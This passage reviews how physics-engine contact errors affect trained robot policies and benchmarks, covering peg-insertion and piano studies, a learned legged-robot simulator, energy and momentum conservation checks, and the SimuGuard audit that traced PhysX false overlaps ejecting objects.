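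The task was to lower a cylinder with a 35 mm radius into a container with a 40 mm inner radius and a funnel inside. The policy observed the cylinder's position and chose its velocity in three directions. It earned reward for moving downward inside the container, plus a large bonus for reaching the target depth. The bonus was larger if the policy got there quickly. After about 20 rounds of training, the Midas policy succeeded in over 90% of tests and the Bullet policy in around 75%.

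Chen and colleagues then ran 200 tests with the policies they had after 30 rounds and recorded where each successfully inserted cylinder ended up. With these dimensions, the cylinder's centre can't be more than 5 mm from the container's centre unless the cylinder cuts into the wall. Every Midas result was inside that limit, but 95% of the Bullet results were outside it, clustered well to one side.

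The Bullet policy had earned its bonus in positions that a solid wall would rule out. This is the most direct evidence in either peg study of a trained policy being rewarded for an overlap, but it doesn't show an exploit, because with a solid wall the funnel might have guided the same cylinder to the centre and the policy might have collected its bonus anyway. Running the Bullet policy in Midas would have settled this, but Chen and colleagues report results for each policy only in the simulator it was trained in. They report no trials on a real robot. The two engines also handle friction and motors differently, so overlap was not the only difference between them.

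Testing a policy only in the simulator where it was trained can hide a serious contact error. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) demonstrates this with an attack on the collision shapes that an engine uses to compute contact. An attacker could alter a beaker's collision shape so that a robot picks it up reliably in simulation but knocks it over in reality. A test that uses the same altered shape would not reveal the error.

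Chen and colleagues also tried a harder version, with a cylinder only 1 mm smaller in radius than the container. The Midas policy succeeded in 85% of tests after 20 rounds of training, but the Bullet policy succeeded in only 2 of 100. Bullet's collision margin probably explains much of this difference. The margin adds 1 mm around shapes, and Chen and colleagues say it cannot be adjusted. In a separate test without learning, it prevented a gripper from fitting a 9 mm beam into a 10 mm notch. It may also have closed most of the gap around the larger cylinder. If so, the contact error made the task nearly impossible and gave the learner nothing to exploit. Contact errors can also reduce a policy's reward in other ways, as with the ejected cans that Zhou and colleagues studied.

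### An exploit that training abandoned

In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World*, Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand in the MuJoCo simulator to play simple tunes, then had it play them on a real keyboard. They scored it with the F1-score, which is 1 when the hand presses all the right keys and no wrong ones.

In one experiment, Zeulner and colleagues removed a reward for touching the piano only with the fingertips. Without it, the policies improved much more slowly. The researchers explain that these policies first exploited MuJoCo's soft contact to force the fingertips into the piano, and took longer to learn proper playing. About two-thirds of the way through training, the policies without the reward caught up with those that had it, and both groups ended with the same score and fingertip technique.

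So more training does not always increase exploitation. A learner may pick up an easy exploit early and drop it after finding a better strategy. But the evidence for the exploit is weak because Zeulner and colleagues do not report how far the fingers sank in or how much reward this earned. They also kept the contact error in both groups and changed only the reward.

The second experiment changed the simulated piano by adding thin, fixed barriers, called fences, between the white keys, so that a finger had to lift before moving to the next key. Without fences, soft contact in the simulator could let a finger pushing sideways press a neighbouring key, which did not happen on the real keyboard. Policies trained with and without fences both scored 0.946 in simulation. On the real keyboard, those trained with fences scored 0.881 and those trained without them scored 0.840.

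The simulated scores didn't show this difference, so a contact error can matter on hardware even when it doesn't raise the simulated return. But the fences also changed the task by preventing the policy from sliding between keys, and sliding might transfer poorly for other reasons, such as inaccurate friction. The experiment supports adding fences for this robot, but it can't separate the effect of soft contact from that of sliding.

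### Why there are so few comparisons

*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, lists simulator artifacts that a policy can learn to exploit: overlap between objects, spurious impulses, and contacts that stick when they should slide. According to the review, which of these a policy can find depends on the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and contact softness. Experimenters could vary any of these settings and retrain the policy, but few studies seem to have done so.

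One reason is that researchers often guard against contact errors from the start. *WristMimic* (2026) raised the number of PhysX position passes from 4 to 10 to keep a simulated humanoid's hands from sinking into objects. *ConCent* (2026) ends a training rollout early if penetration becomes severe. These precautions are sensible, but measuring their effect on exploitation also requires training policies without them.

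Another reason is that researchers seldom measure the error. Abuelsamen examined 113 learning methods for robot hands and found none that reported how deep the hand sank into an object in the simulated physics that the policy ran in. Success rates can't replace this measurement. Abuelsamen cites an earlier grasping study in which a policy could succeed more often when the hand and object overlapped deeply in the grasp it copied, because the object got caught in the hand's mesh and could not fall.

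*Blind Precise Assembly* (Bronars, Park and colleagues, 2026) had most of what a controlled experiment needs, but it compared simulated hole shapes in drop tests without training a policy on each. The team trained an arm to insert pegs without cameras or force sensors, and it succeeded in 173 of 237 trials on real hardware. MuJoCo needs a hole to be built from simpler solid pieces or described by a distance function, and the automatic methods for doing this were too inaccurate for tight fits. Two left solid material inside the hole, and a third missed contacts. The team wrote a program that builds the hole from exact pieces. When they dropped a centred peg from 1 mm above the hole, it fell through their version but stopped on the rim or jammed in the other three at default settings.

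Two other recent studies change the physics or the simulated objects, but neither isolates a solver error. *CLASH* (2026) replaces an engine's collision calculation with a neural network that predicts how real collisions turn out. Policies trained with this network transferred more reliably to a real robot, but the network can correct both numerical flaws and modelling gaps, so the improvement could come from either. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) trained policies on simulated objects with moving parts, some of which behaved inconsistently. Some policies succeeded by pushing repeatedly to counteract the faulty motion, which the paper describes as exploiting simulator artifacts. However, this behaviour isn't an exploit if the task would be easier with a correct object.

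### The same symptom in a learned simulator

A policy can succeed in simulation and fail elsewhere without any numerical flaw. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, 50 times per simulated second. A policy can train entirely on these predictions, a method called training in imagination. Singh rebuilt the network, trained it on about 160 seconds of recorded walking, and tested the resulting policies in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot. The MuJoCo model was a reasonable test because the walking policy released by the network's original developers fell there in only 1 of 80 episodes.

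Policies trained in three rebuilt networks fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes, although at most 0.2% of their imagined rollouts had ended in a fall. Their imagined returns were between 3.79 and 5.13. A policy trained in the developers' own network had a lower imagined return, 2.07, but fell in only 10% of MuJoCo episodes. Anyone choosing a policy by its imagined return would therefore have picked one of the worst.

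The recording explains much of this. The robot never fell in it, so the rebuilt networks had no examples of falls to learn from. Even when Singh gave them the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' policy.

A physics engine's equations make an unbalanced robot fall, but Singh's networks had not learned this. This is a modelling gap, because the networks would still predict an upright robot even if their predictions were computed more precisely.

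More data did not immediately solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, many with heavy noise or random motion, and trained new networks on them. In the network trained on the full set, the policy learned to end each imagined rollout almost at once, because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed the reward for walking. Singh traces part of this failure to two mistakes, poorly scaled training data and too little training, so broader data could still help.

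Predicting ordinary walking more accurately did not reliably help either. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' network and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 then predicted recorded walking better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk.

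## Conservation checks and other tests against physical laws

Few of these training experiments measured the simulator's error. Physical laws make some errors measurable without a trained policy or a second simulator. Energy and momentum cannot come from nowhere, so a conservation check adds them up before and after each physics step and flags any change that the known forces do not explain.

### The passive test

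The simplest conservation check uses a robot with nothing driving it or slowing it down. The tester switches off the motors, sets friction and damping to zero, moves the robot clear of anything it could touch, gives it a push and lets it swing. Its total energy should then stay constant:

E = sum over all parts of (½mv² + ½ω·Iω + mgz)

where m is a part's mass, v its speed, ω its spin, I its inertia and z its height. With gravity off too, a robot that floats freely must also keep the same linear momentum (mass times velocity, added over all its parts) and the same angular momentum, the equivalent for rotation.

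An integrator's measured energy error can depend on the length of the test. *Interactive Physically-Based Simulation of Roadheader Robot* (2022) compared five integrators and found that fourth-order Runge–Kutta conserved energy well over short runs but drifted over long ones, while the error of semi-implicit Euler settled within a small range. A learner's rollouts usually last seconds or minutes, so a short test is closer to what a policy could exploit. *Linear-Time Variational Integrators in Maximal Coordinates* (2020) simulated an hour of a double pendulum's motion with a 10 ms step. The energy error grew substantially under an explicit integrator but not under a variational one.

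Energy can also drift downward. In *A Linear-Time Variational Integrator for Multibody Systems* (2016), a chain of linked bodies lost energy under an Euler method with a 1 ms step. This loss is still an error, but it gives a learner no extra energy to exploit.

The momentum test works even with the motors on, because motors can't change the path of an airborne robot's centre of mass. With gravity on, the centre of mass must lose about 0.05 m/s of upward speed in every 5 ms step. The flying humanoid on the PyBullet forum would fail this test.

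### Accounting for a driven robot's energy

A walking robot's energy changes all the time, so the tester has to account for where it comes from and where it goes. The power balance for one step is

r = (E′ − E) − W + D

where E and E′ are the energy before and after the step, W is the work done by the motors and D is the energy lost to damping. The residual, r, should be close to zero. A motor's work is its torque times the joint's speed times h, and the loss in a joint is its damping coefficient times the speed squared times h.

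For example, a 1 kg foot slides on a vertical rail. A motor pushes it up with 20 N, and the rail has a damping coefficient of 2 N·s/m. At the start of a 5 ms step the foot is at rest, 4 mm inside the floor. The contact solver clears the whole overlap in one step, which takes an upward speed of 0.8 m/s, and the foot keeps that speed. Using the average of the power at the start and end of the step, the account is:

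| Item | Energy |
|---|---|
| Kinetic energy gained | 0.320 J |
| Gravitational energy gained by rising 4 mm | 0.039 J |
| Motor work, subtracted | −0.040 J |
| Damping loss, added back | 0.003 J |
| Residual | 0.322 J |

The motor supplied about a ninth of the energy the foot gained. The average is crude here because the speed jumps during the step, but the motor's force times the distance moved still leaves more than 0.28 J unexplained.

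A soft floor could legitimately return energy that the foot had stored in it. If the foot's weight and a motor pushing down with 20 N had slowly pressed the foot 4 mm into the floor, they would have done only 0.12 J of work. A fast landing could have stored more, so the tester should also add up the residuals from just before the foot touched the floor until just after it left. A clearly positive sum means that the contact added energy.

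### Setting the threshold

Even a simulator that works correctly leaves a small residual, because the integrator and the averaging are both approximate. To find its normal size, the tester can run the same robot through ordinary movements in the air, with the same physics step and motor forces, and record the largest residual. For the foot on its rail, semi-implicit Euler leaves about 0.0012 J per step when the motor pushes up with 20 N. A threshold of ten times that, 0.012 J, is far below the 0.322 J in the example. With the motor off, this threshold would detect the solver pushing a resting foot out of about 0.6 mm of overlap in one step.

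A policy could gain a little energy at every step and still stay under this threshold. At 0.005 J per step, the foot would gain 5 J in five seconds, enough to lift it half a metre. The running total therefore needs its own threshold, which the tester can set by measuring how far the total drifts in contact-free runs of the same length.

Repeating the test with a shorter step helps separate normal error from a contact fault. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) measured the power balance of a simulated two-link pendulum under a constant torque. The mean residual was about 0.0025 J at a 50 ms step, 0.0001 J at 10 ms and 0.000006 J at 2 ms, so it shrank roughly with the square of the step. In contrast, the energy added by clearing a fixed overlap in one step grows as the step gets shorter.

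Averaging the power over each step also matters. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tried to estimate the pendulum's joint damping from its recorded motion alone, in 15 combinations of damping and step size. With averaged power, they got a clear answer in 14 of the 15, all within 0.33% of the true value. With only the power at the start of each step, they got a clear answer in two, and the damping was wrong by up to 96%.

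### What engine tests have found

*Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compares identical models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, PhysX and ODE, an older open-source engine. One model was a chain of five bodies with frictionless hinges, whose kinetic energy and angular momentum should stay constant. The others were a hand gripping an object, a falling humanoid and a heap of 27 capsules.

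Because most robots conserve no known quantity, Erez and colleagues also measured self-consistency. They simulated each model with a time step of 1/64 ms and used the result as that engine's reference path. They then restarted the engine from points along this path with longer steps, up to 32 ms, and measured how far the bodies strayed from it. Keeping these runs short prevented chaotic motion from magnifying small differences.

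Overall, MuJoCo did best on the robotics tests and the game engines did best on the game-like ones. Erez and colleagues developed MuJoCo, and every engine still in use has changed since, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The more lasting lesson is that stability can hide inaccuracy. They noted that game engines added artificial damping to stay stable, and that Havok and PhysX ignored Coriolis forces, which arise when one moving part is attached to another that rotates. An engine that omits a force at every step size can give consistent results across step sizes and still be wrong.

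Howell and colleagues used a similar method to compare their engine, Dojo, with MuJoCo. They simulated a humanoid floating without gravity, contact or damping, and applied random torques to its joints for one second. It started at rest, so its total momentum should have stayed at zero. They then measured its energy over 100 seconds. In MuJoCo, both momentum and energy drifted at every step size tested, from 1 to 100 ms. In Dojo, momentum stayed at zero to machine precision and energy oscillated slightly without drifting, as expected of its variational integrator. The test involved no contact, so it can't show whether either engine's contact solver adds energy.

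Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, compared simulators with about 1,560 motion-capture recordings of real objects. They tested Isaac Sim, which used PhysX for rigid bodies; Genesis, which has its own solver; and Newton, which used MuJoCo's. They entered the measured properties of each object and left the other settings at their defaults. For a swinging metal ball, they defined energy loss as

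energy loss = (initial energy − final energy) / initial energy

so a negative value means that the pendulum gained energy.

| Measure | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum's energy loss (ideal: 0) | 0.034 | −0.041 | 0.022 |
| Pendulum's period, relative to the real one | 1.10 | 2.47 | 1.09 |
| Momentum passed on by a Newton's cradle, relative to the real one | 0.20 | No valid run | 0.26 |

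Only Genesis gained energy, 4.1% over 100 seconds. The slow spring under explicit Euler gained about as much in one second. Genesis's gain was so slow that it would hardly help a learner, although faster movements might gain more. Its error in the pendulum's period was much larger, with each swing taking almost two and a half times as long as the real pendulum's.

The cradle results show another weakness of checking totals. The momentum that fails to reach the last ball may still be in the middle balls, so the total can be right while each ball moves wrongly. The simulators also did badly on a bouncing rubber ball, where even the best one strayed 15.6 times as far from the average real path as a typical real bounce did. Modelling gaps may cause some of the error in these comparisons with reality, whereas the pendulum's energy should stay constant in any simulator without damping.

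Contact can reduce a system's energy but shouldn't increase it without a source. Seabra and colleagues let a flat cuboid tumble on the ground for 30 seconds. In PhysX, run through Unity, its energy kept rising and it bounced higher and higher. In Havok, the cuboid gained some energy but then settled, possibly because Havok resolves ambiguous contacts with the lowest-energy outcome. *ComFree-Sim* applied a similar one-sided test to friction by dropping a cube with a sideways speed of 2 m/s onto a floor. Across a wide range of contact settings, the sideways speed only fell. This rules out friction that speeds the cube up, but the friction could still be too strong or too weak.

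### Identifying the broken law

An energy check can reveal an error without identifying its cause. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael developed a diagnostic to identify the cause, using two standard learning environments, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint) and Reacher (a two-link arm that moves its fingertip to a target).

The diagnostic starts from polynomial equations that a correct simulator's output must satisfy. Some are constraints that hold in every state, whatever the motors do. For example, if an observation gives a joint angle as its cosine c and sine s, then c² + s² − 1 = 0. In Reacher, the fingertip's position must also match the joint angles and link lengths. Other equations describe conserved quantities, such as Acrobot's energy, which can start at any value but must stay constant while the motor is off.

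A computer can reduce the constraints to a standard form called a reduced Gröbner basis, which is the same for any two equivalent sets of equations. Comparing these bases shows exactly whether two simulators obey the same constraints. Conserved quantities generally have no such standard form.

Screening, the first stage, measures how badly each equation fails in a trusted simulator and in the one under test. For energy, it measures how much the value varies along each run. A statistical test then identifies the equations that fail by more in the simulator under test. Screening ignores residuals below 10⁻⁸, because rounding alone can cause them. Without this cutoff, a version of screening that split each run into blocks raised false alarms in 10.2% of comparisons between two healthy copies of Acrobot, instead of the intended 1%.

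The second stage, attribution, tries to identify which physical constant is wrong. It searches the recorded motion for the polynomial that varies least along each run, then tries to match that polynomial to the known formula by changing one constant at a time. If only changing the second link's mass, from 1.0 to 1.3, gives a close match, that mass is the likely fault. If no constant gives a close match, attribution reports that instead of choosing the closest one.

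Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested both stages on 15 deliberate faults and two healthy simulators:

| Kind of fault | Number | Example | What fails | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | 7 | A link's mass is 1.3, not 1.0 | Energy, or fingertip position | Names the right constant in all 7 |
| Wrong equation of motion | 2 | A missing Coriolis term | Energy | No constant explains either |
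| Numerical | 2 | Explicit Euler in place of Runge–Kutta | Energy | No constant explains either |
| Faulty observation | 4 | A sine and a cosine swapped | Mostly c² + s² = 1 | No constant explains 3; not applicable to 1 |

With noise-free data, screening detected all 15 faults, identified the right equations each time and raised no false alarms. With random noise of 0.001 added to the observations, screening detected 12 of them, and attribution identified only two of the seven wrong constants. This sensitivity to noise matters less for simulators than for real robots, because simulators can supply noise-free data.

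The results depend more on the equations than on the statistics. Given the same residuals, a standard statistical test identified the right equations for 14 of the 15 faults. A tester who already knows a robot's energy formula can therefore get most of the benefit from a simpler program.

### Why integration errors leave the constraints intact

Only two of the 15 faults are numerical flaws: the switch to explicit Euler, and a step of 0.2 s instead of 0.005 s. Neither breaks a constraint, so a test of the constraints alone would miss both. Suppose a joint should reach 30°, but explicit Euler takes it to 31°. The cosine and sine of 31° still satisfy c² + s² = 1, and the fingertip is still in the right place for an arm bent at 31°. The integrator affects which state comes next but does not change how the numbers within a state are related. The formula for the energy also stays the same, because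 the masses and lengths have not changed, but the energy's value drifts.

Mechanisms whose links form a closed loop are an exception, because the engine has to keep the loop closed. *Linear-Time Variational Integrators in Maximal Coordinates* simulated a loop of four links in a package that constrained only their accelerations, and the loop gradually came apart. Measuring the gap at the joint would reveal that error directly.

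Attribution gives the same result for a numerical flaw as for a missing Coriolis term, but shortening the time step can show which one is present. Under Runge–Kutta, Acrobot's relative energy error over 40 seconds fell from 0.065% at a 0.2 s step to 0.00000002% at 0.01 s. In a version of Acrobot without one Coriolis term, the error levelled off at about 0.017% as the step got shorter.

The integrator's normal drift also limits what a conservation check can detect. At Acrobot's default step of 0.2 s, energy drifted by 0.36% over 100 seconds, and screening could not identify even a 30% error in the second link's mass or the first link's length. At 0.05 s, the drift was 0.0004%, and screening identified errors of 0.1%. If an engine uses a coarse step, its ordinary error can therefore hide a steady source of extra energy.

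Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also looked for unintended changes between published versions of eleven learning environments. They compared 350 pairs of releases, using the same starting state and actions for both releases in each pair. All 275 pairs of the simpler environments matched exactly, and none of the 75 MuJoCo pairs showed a change in the physics. In 13 pairs of an inverted double pendulum, the runs eventually separated widely, although their first steps differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. In one traced pair, the gap grew tenfold about every 32 steps. Chaotic motion magnifies rounding differences in this way, so a comparison of such runs should look at the first step.

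The audit found an inconsistency in Reacher, which reads the fingertip's position from a slightly earlier stage of the step than the joint angles. The mismatch is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect any policy. The audit could not show that the physics was right, because two releases with the same contact flaw would match perfectly.

The diagnostic is also of little use for walking robots. It found no usable equations in Hopper and HalfCheetah, two standard locomotion environments, because motors, damping and ground contact keep changing the energy. A tester can still calculate a power balance for these robots, but has to account for the contacts separately.

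### Errors that the balance misses

Contact normally removes energy, so a solver that removes too little can still pass a check for rising energy. Suppose a 1 kg foot lands at 1 m/s and should stop dead, but the solver sends it back up at 0.8 m/s. The foot keeps 0.32 J that it should have lost, but its energy still falls by 0.18 J, so the check misses the error. To catch it, the tester has to calculate how much energy the contact should have removed. In a simple head-on impact with coefficient of restitution e, the foot should keep a fraction e² of its kinetic energy. A sliding contact should lose the friction coefficient μ times the normal force times the distance slid.

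Including the engine's own contact forces in the balance can hide the error. In the example of the foot on the rail, the floor's push accounts for nearly all of the 0.322 J, so subtracting its work would leave almost no residual. The balance would then show only that the engine had applied its faulty force consistently.

Errors can also cancel. An integrator might remove 1 J per second from a robot's springy legs while contact errors add 1 J per second back. The total energy over a rollout would look right, but step-by-step residuals would show small losses in the air and sudden gains at each contact.

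Other flaws do not affect the energy balance. If an engine misses a collision, the body passes through the wall at the same velocity, so its energy and momentum stay constant. An object that hangs motionless from an open gripper gains no energy. A foot with too much grip gains none either, because friction does no work on a foot that stays still.

These flaws break other laws, which a program can test directly. No part should pass through a solid surface. The normal force should never pull, and friction should stay within Coulomb's limit, even at a foot that doesn't move. With soft contact, the test must tolerate some overlap, and a shorter time step may not reduce that overlap. When Howell and colleagues dropped a humanoid in MuJoCo, its feet sank 28 mm into the floor at a 10 ms step and 46 mm at 1 ms.

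Every check covers only the states that the test visits. Seabra and colleagues simulated a hanging chain in their own engine. With 100 links, the energy gains were negligible, but with 500 links and the same settings, the energy rose enormously. Similarly, a swinging robot can pass every passive test in an engine that throws it into the air when its foot wedges in a corner. To find out whether a particular policy exploits such a flaw, a tester has to calculate the balance on that policy's own rollouts.

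## Auditing recorded runs step by step

A tester needs a record of every physics step to calculate an energy balance on a policy's own rollouts, but a benchmark's success rate shows only which runs failed. Zhou and colleagues, who studied the cans that shot out of baskets, built a tool called SimuGuard that records every step. It searches each run for contact artifacts, meaning motion that begins at a contact and that neither gravity nor real contact forces can explain.

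SimuGuard was attached to five benchmarks that score robot-control models on household and workshop tasks. RoboTwin 2.0, RoboDojo and RoboLab run on PhysX, while LIBERO and RoboCasa run on MuJoCo. Most of the analysis concerns two models on RoboTwin: LingBot-VA, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions, and HyVLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into actions.

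### Finding the suspicious steps

SimuGuard records the motor commands before each physics step, then the position and velocity of every body and the depth and impulse of every contact. It uses three stages to check the objects the robot is supposed to handle.

The first stage looks for sudden motion at a contact. On RoboTwin, where a step lasts 4 ms, an object becomes a candidate if it has touched something in the last 40 ms, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. Gravity changes an object's velocity by only 0.04 m/s in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 cm within 240 ms, and either fly free for 16 ms or keep colliding violently with its container.

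A bottle dropped into a bin can pass the first stage, so the second stage allows for falling. Free fall through a height Δz gives an object a speed of √(2gΔz), and SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object moves more than 1.5 times that fast. After a 10 cm drop, for example, the object would have to exceed 2.1 m/s. In ten runs of a task that puts bottles in a dustbin, the second stage removed all 20 candidate events.

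The third stage deals with objects that the robot moves indirectly. If the robot's base shoves a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves at the basket's speed. SimuGuard therefore finds every body that touched both the object and the robot in the previous 40 ms, and drops the event if the object's speed is less than 1.5 times that of the fastest such body.

These comparisons are simpler than an energy balance because they use only speeds, heights and contacts. But they miss slow errors, such as an object that creeps or hangs from an open gripper. They also cover only the handled objects, so detecting a flying humanoid would require the momentum test.

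### Replaying a run exactly

A flagged event might not have affected the result. To find out, Zhou and colleagues repeated the run exactly up to the event, then altered the event. Any earlier mismatch could also have changed the result, because contact magnifies tiny differences.

SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its seed, the number that fixes the random starting layout, and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. Across 96 failed RoboTwin runs, totalling 2.42 million steps, the replay matched every recorded number. Starting from a saved state halfway through does not work because PhysX cannot restore its internal contact data, so the replayed path drifts from the recorded one by millimetres or centimetres.

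Some inputs needed for a replay are easy to overlook. LIBERO's supporting code changes the contact solver's starting guess between steps. SimuGuard ran 33 replays without these changes and none matched the recording, but all 400 matched when it restored the recorded values. RoboTwin's success check uses how far the robot was told to open its gripper, and leaving that out changed the verdict in 5 of 12 replays.

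A rerun is a replay with one simulation setting changed, and the timing of the change matters. When Zhou and colleagues applied changes from the first step, even failed runs without an artifact became successes, so they could learn little about artifacts from those reruns. They therefore made the change 0.1 s before the first artifact. For their main estimates, they capped the ejected object's depenetration velocity at 1 m/s and lifted the cap 0.2 s after the artifact. As a control, they applied the same short cap to 133 runs without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

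### A can that left at 22 m/s

In one run, LingBot-VA places a 10 g can in a thin-walled basket and lets go. The can is drifting at 0.2 m/s. One physics step later it is moving at 22 m/s and has gained 2.4 J, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. The jump is too brief for the benchmark's cameras to capture, so the video doesn't show its cause.

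For that step, PhysX reported the can as 27.5 mm inside the basket wall. The engine builds both objects from small solid pieces, and the two pieces it reported as overlapping were 21 mm apart when the step began. At 0.2 m/s the can could move less than 1 mm in the step, so the overlap was false. Clearing 27.5 mm in one step takes 6.9 m/s, which is the speed the d/h rule predicts. This launch was about three times as fast, though the typical ejection fits the rule better.

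Zhou and colleagues traced the false overlap to PhysX's distance computation. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, finds the closest points of two solid pieces with an algorithm called GJK, after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi. GJK approaches the answer through a series of points, lines and triangles. A triangle with almost no area is hard to handle numerically, so the code rejects any triangle for which

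|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two of its sides, in metres. The left side equals four times the square of the triangle's area, so the code rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm². The limit comes from the precision of the computer's numbers and takes no account of the size of the objects. Small pieces of a thin wall can easily produce triangles below it.

After rejecting a triangle, GJK falls back to a line and can stop too early, with two points that are not the closest. The next part of the code uses these points to choose a face of one of the pieces and can choose the one on the far side. If it does, it reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap, which the contact solver clears in a single step.

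To check this explanation, Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. It reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, some between cans and baskets and the rest between bowls. PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the limit to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². With only this change, all 20 false contacts disappeared, while four real overlaps kept their depth. PhysX 5.4.0 therefore already fixes this fault, but SAPIEN, the simulator RoboTwin runs in, still came with the older version.

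The 300-pose stress test started from real overlaps, so it shows how the solver handles an overlap, whether or not the overlap should exist. Making the can ten times heavier barely helped, since PhysX still threw it in 90% of poses. Of the PhysX settings that Zhou and colleagues tried, only the cap on depenetration velocity changed that share much. In PhysX the can typically left at 0.13 m/s when the overlap was under 10 mm and at 9.4 m/s when it was deeper, so a tester who tried only shallow overlaps would have found nothing wrong.

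NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies that overlap when created "may explode". It recommends the cap and says more velocity passes may also help. But in the stress test, raising both position and velocity passes made the can leave faster, so turning up every solver setting could make the problem worse.

### What the smaller threshold did

Zhou and colleagues then changed only this threshold in a copy of RoboTwin's engine. They tested the repair by running the models afresh on five tasks that involve thin-walled containers. Replaying old runs would not have worked, because the threshold also affects ordinary contacts while the robot grips an object, so the recorded actions soon stop matching the scene.

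| Model and measure | Released engine | Repaired engine |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA: successes | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| LingBot-VA: runs with an artifact | 12 | 0 |
| HyVLA: successes | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| HyVLA: runs with an artifact | 40 | 1 |

LingBot-VA's higher success rate is modest evidence on its own. Of the 83 starting layouts shared by the two sets of runs, it succeeded on eight only in the repaired engine and on two only in the released one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. HyVLA's larger sample and the near disappearance of artifacts are stronger evidence. The repair barely changed results on 39 ordinary tasks, where LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 runs with it and 721 without it.

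The repair may also make the benchmark better at predicting how models perform on real robots. Zhou and colleagues ranked five models in both engines and on a real two-armed robot. The rank correlation with the real results, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.40 to 0.97. But each model had only 30 real trials, and some models next to each other in the real ranking differed by a single success.

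The smaller threshold prevents only one kind of false overlap. In a test where a heavy cube lands on a light one, PhysX lets a real overlap grow to 32 mm and then throws the light cube out at 63 m/s, with or without the repair. The version of PhysX that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) has a separate fault. On RoboDojo it reported a tube as about 13 mm inside a rack, but the ordinary version found no overlap when started from the same state. Zhou and colleagues have not yet found the cause in the GPU code.

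### Unearned failures and unearned successes

LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 original runs on the five container tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 with the short cap, 21 passed. The error also helped the model in some runs, since 10 of the 19 successes that contained an artifact failed on replay. Most of the 19 came from the can task, where an ejected can sometimes lands back in the basket.

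Counting the changes in both directions raises LingBot-VA's success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. Correcting only the failures would raise it to 91.2%, which would be too generous. Dropping every run with an artifact gives 98.0%, but this assumes the dropped runs were no harder than the rest.

The replay shows that the recorded result depended on how the engine handled a few tenths of a second. It can't show exactly what result the model should have received, because it repeats actions the model chose in response to the original events. If the can had stayed in the basket, the model might have done something else next.

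Artifacts also affected which layouts the benchmark included. RoboTwin first runs a scripted demonstration on each layout and skips the layout if the demonstration fails. It skipped 22 layouts on the can task. The demonstration had an artifact in 16 of these, and 13 of those 16 passed with the cap. The benchmark therefore discarded some of the layouts where the engine was most likely to throw the can, so its scores may understate the problem.

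Each of the ten lost successes depended on a simulator error, as an exploit does, but an exploit is also learned behaviour. Zhou and colleagues audited evaluation runs of finished models, and did not show that training had rewarded either model for ejecting objects or that the models' actions were directed at ejecting them. The flaw caused LingBot-VA more failures than successes, which makes a learned exploit less likely in this case.

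### Stuck objects and bad starting positions

The audit also found that 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or a table, by as much as 37.7 mm. MuJoCo pushes these objects out at up to 1.83 m/s. They come to rest before the policy acts, so the effect on scores was small. The model tested on LIBERO succeeded in 96.2% of runs that began with this fault and 94.8% of the others. A learner that could act from the first step might have been able to use the push.

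On RoboLab, some objects stayed attached to an open gripper. The main detector can miss these objects because they may not move suddenly, so Zhou and colleagues wrote a separate rule. It flags a run if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 runs. The team checked 20 clips and found the object sticking to the gripper or passing through it in 10 of them. Only five of the 179 flagged runs succeeded, so these models gained little from the error, but a policy rewarded for lifting objects could benefit from a gripper that holds them without closing.

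Artifacts were rarer and slower on the two MuJoCo benchmarks, with 7 in 700 runs and none above 1.6 m/s. MuJoCo can still report false contacts. In one run it reported a mug as 243 mm inside part of a microwave, while its own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm. Clearing 243 mm in one 2 ms step would take a speed of over 120 m/s, but soft contact spread the correction over time and the mug moved away at 1.57 m/s. Soft contact can therefore make a detection fault much harder to notice.

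### How far to trust a flag

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Five robotics engineers watched 60 clips of RoboTwin's can task without knowing where each came from. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 clips the detector had flagged, a precision of 0.925, and in none of the 20 other clips of fast motion.

The same thresholds were much less precise on RoboLab and RoboDojo, with estimated precision of 26% and 30%. The team based these estimates on 400 runs that one researcher watched. Many of RoboLab's false alarms came from a shelf rack sliding on a table and from fruit that started inside its plate. The detector missed few artifacts, though. In 200 unflagged runs, the researcher found only one, an object stuck to a gripper.

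Human review therefore changes the scores. One model succeeded in 28.1% of its RoboLab runs. Dropping every flagged run would raise its success rate to 29.9%, but the rate is 28.5% after allowing for false alarms.

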